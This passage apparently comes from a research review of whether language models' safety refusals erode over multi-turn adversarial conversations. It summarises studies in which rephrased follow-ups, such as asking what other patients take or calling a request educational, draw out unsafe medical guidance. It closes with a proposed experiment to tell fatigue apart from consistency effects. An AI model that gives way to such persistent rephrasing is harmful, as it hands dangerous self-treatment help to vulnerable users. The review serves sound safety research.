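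Growing pressure doesn't fully explain the decline either. The classifier labeled a growing share of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on, about half or more after depth 30 to 40, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. But a mild message, such as a request for more detail, can still serve a harmful goal, so the user may have become subtler rather than less persistent.

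In every conversation, the text grew longer as the user persisted and the model's concessions accumulated, so Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) notes a similar problem in its tests of models that accept images, where later turns combined longer dialogue with stronger attacks.

Other comparisons do not show a steady decline in refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates in single-turn and multi-turn tests of eight models that use software tools. Four refused more in the multi-turn test and four less, though the two tests differed in other ways. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a pilot study of 15 adversarial conversations in which all the failures came in the first two rounds and models that held out tended to refuse more firmly later.

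### Unsafe medical answers that became rarer again

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) used conversations of only three turns, but kept the user's messages the same for every model. In each of 500 scenarios, a user describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat it themselves, and asks for guidance on medication. In the next two messages, the user seeks the same guidance in other ways, such as asking what other patients take or calling the question educational. An answer counts as unsafe if it helps the user carry out the plan, even if it contains a warning.

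The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the eight models, and for all eight together.

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2 | 40.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4 | 65.8 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 91.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| All eight models | 26.4 | 63.0 | 53.1 |

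At the third turn, unsafe answers became rarer in seven models and stayed level in the eighth. If each refusal used up some of a limited capacity to refuse, the third turn should have had the most unsafe answers. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe answer at the second turn, 495 had a safe one at the third.

Among conversations that began with a safe answer, at least 70% of those with an unsafe answer at the second turn had another at the third, compared with 17% of the 1,350 that had no unsafe answer at the second turn. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a model rested when it gave in and so refused more easily afterwards, as someone defending the fatigue account could argue.

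This does not prove that giving in once leads a model to give in again. Some models and scenarios produce unsafe answers at every turn, and they make up much of the second group. The mix of follow-up questions could also explain why the third turn was safer than the second.

The wording of the follow-up mattered a great deal. Among conversations that began with a safe answer, the second answer was unsafe in 79.9% of those where the user asked about other people's treatment, but in only 21.5% of those where the user asked about getting the medicine from a pharmacy. The number of earlier refusals can't explain this difference, because the model had given exactly one safe answer before each follow-up. The follow-ups were not randomly assigned to scenarios, so the illnesses involved may explain part of the difference.

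### Holding on to "none of the above"

A related test looks at abstention, where a model declines to choose any of the answers offered. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned medical exam questions into conversations with 17 models. In one version, the model first chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. It then receives the other wrong answers one at a time, and can keep its answer or switch. In the other, all the suggestions are wrong, and the model should stick to "none of the above".

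Guo and colleagues report that spreading the options for US medical licensing exam questions over several turns lowered the average rate of correct answers by 16.4 percentage points and the average rate of abstentions by 32.4. They conclude that larger models are better than smaller ones at keeping correct answers but lose more of their abstentions.

The figures for lost abstentions are unreliable. Each model's baseline, its single-turn abstention rate, is identical to its single-turn accuracy on questions that include the right answer, so the 32.4 points seem to compare two different tasks. The figures also conflict with the paper's text, which reports single-turn abstention rates near or below chance for several large models.

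The rates at the end of the conversation do not depend on that baseline. The table shows how often selected models kept the correct response through every turn.

| Model | Kept the right answer (%) | Kept "none of the above" (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.2 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.9 | 6.1 |
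| GPT-5.2 | 89.8 | 69.5 |

Guo and colleagues report that in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, the larger model was better at keeping right answers but worse at keeping abstentions. In Qwen3, however, the larger model did far worse on both. GPT-5.2 did best on both, so larger models don't inevitably lose abstentions.

These scores do not show that resistance weakens from turn to turn. A conversation counts as a success only if the model never switches, so a model with a constant 10% chance of switching at each turn would succeed in 73% of three-turn conversations.

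A two-turn test gives a better idea of why models stop abstaining. After abstaining once, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's suggested answer 93.1% of the time when it was right and 4.2% of the time when it was wrong. Qwen3 32B switched about half the time in both cases, which looks like deference to the user. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because the model had abstained only once. These abstentions also involve no harmful request, so they show how models respond to repeated suggestions, not how well safety refusals hold up.

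### What one earlier refusal does

Jordan's experiments on the door-in-the-face technique come closest to a direct test. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that 50% of people agreed to a request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of people who heard only the smaller request. One explanation is that people feel obliged to return a concession. A refusal can therefore make someone more likely to agree to the next request without tiring them.

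Jordan tried this on nine commercial models with 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its problems. The model got the question on its own, after a harmless question on the same topic, after refusing an exaggerated version of the request, or after refusing an exaggerated request on an unrelated topic.

The unrelated refusal is the best test of fatigue. It made Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more likely to answer the next question, by 16.8 and 10.7 percentage points, as expected if refusing causes fatigue. But it made five other models less likely to answer, each by at least 11.8 points. If refusing fatigued models in general, the effect should not reverse from one model to another.

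The content of the refused request also mattered, although under the fatigue account it shouldn't. All nine models answered more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one. In Opus 5, the related refusal raised the rate from 29.3% to 65.8%. Jordan suggests that a model favors answers consistent with its earlier refusal, and that giving a hedged opinion doesn't contradict a refusal to present one as fact.

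An earlier turn can have an effect even without a refusal. All nine models became less likely to give the opinion after answering the harmless question, by an average of 17.8 points. This effect would not show up in tests that compare a long conversation only with a single request. However, Jordan's experiment included only one earlier turn, and its questions asked for opinions rather than dangerous help. It also lacked a harmless question on an unrelated topic, so the effect of the unrelated refusal may come partly from the change of subject.

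Jordan cites two other findings in which refusals were followed by more refusals. In a 2025 study of multilingual attacks, 54.7% of attacks succeeded overall, but only 6.6% did when the model's first response was a refusal. That difference may arise because some models and requests produce refusals throughout a conversation. Zeming Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that attacks succeeded less often when invented examples of refusals were put into the context. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers added the refusals themselves.

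### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No study seems to have varied the number of earlier refusals in a long conversation while keeping its length the same. In tests with no earlier refusals in the context, Hadeliya and colleagues found that length alone affected how often some models refused. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with up to 50,000 added tokens, then more as the text neared the model's context limit.

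Researchers could write four conversations of 60 exchanges, with the same number of tokens and the same harmful request at the end. The first would contain 40 refusals of unrelated harmful requests, the second would contain four, and the third would be neutral until the final request. In the fourth, the user would keep pursuing the final request and be refused 40 times. Each model would also get the final request in a fresh context.

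The researchers should write the earlier replies themselves instead of letting each model produce its own. Otherwise, conversations with many refusals would come mostly from models that refuse readily. Jamil and Schmitt suggest improving their test in a similar way, by starting every conversation with the same safe reply.

The table gives the change each explanation predicts in the chance of a final refusal, compared with the neutral conversation.

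| Explanation | After 40 unrelated refusals | After 40 refusals of the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Lower | Lower |
| Goal neglect | Higher | Higher |
| Consistency with earlier replies | Higher | Higher |
| Persistent pressure | No change | Lower |
| Length alone | No change | No change |

Several of these effects could occur together and partly cancel out. The conversation with four refusals would help show whether the effect grows with the number of refusals. Goal neglect and consistency would produce the same results here, but deleting the earlier refusals, as in the proposed test with queues of customer messages, would distinguish them.

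The experiment would need many conversations, because models refuse most openly harmful requests. Detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% with 80% power takes about 430 independent conversations in each condition. Measuring the log-probability margin could reveal smaller changes.

Another version of the experiment could replace one early refusal with a partial concession and keep everything else the same. If refusals failed mainly after the concession, the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies would explain failures in long adversarial conversations better than fatigue. Developers could then try removing unsafe replies from the context before the model continues, which would not help if the number of earlier refusals were the cause.
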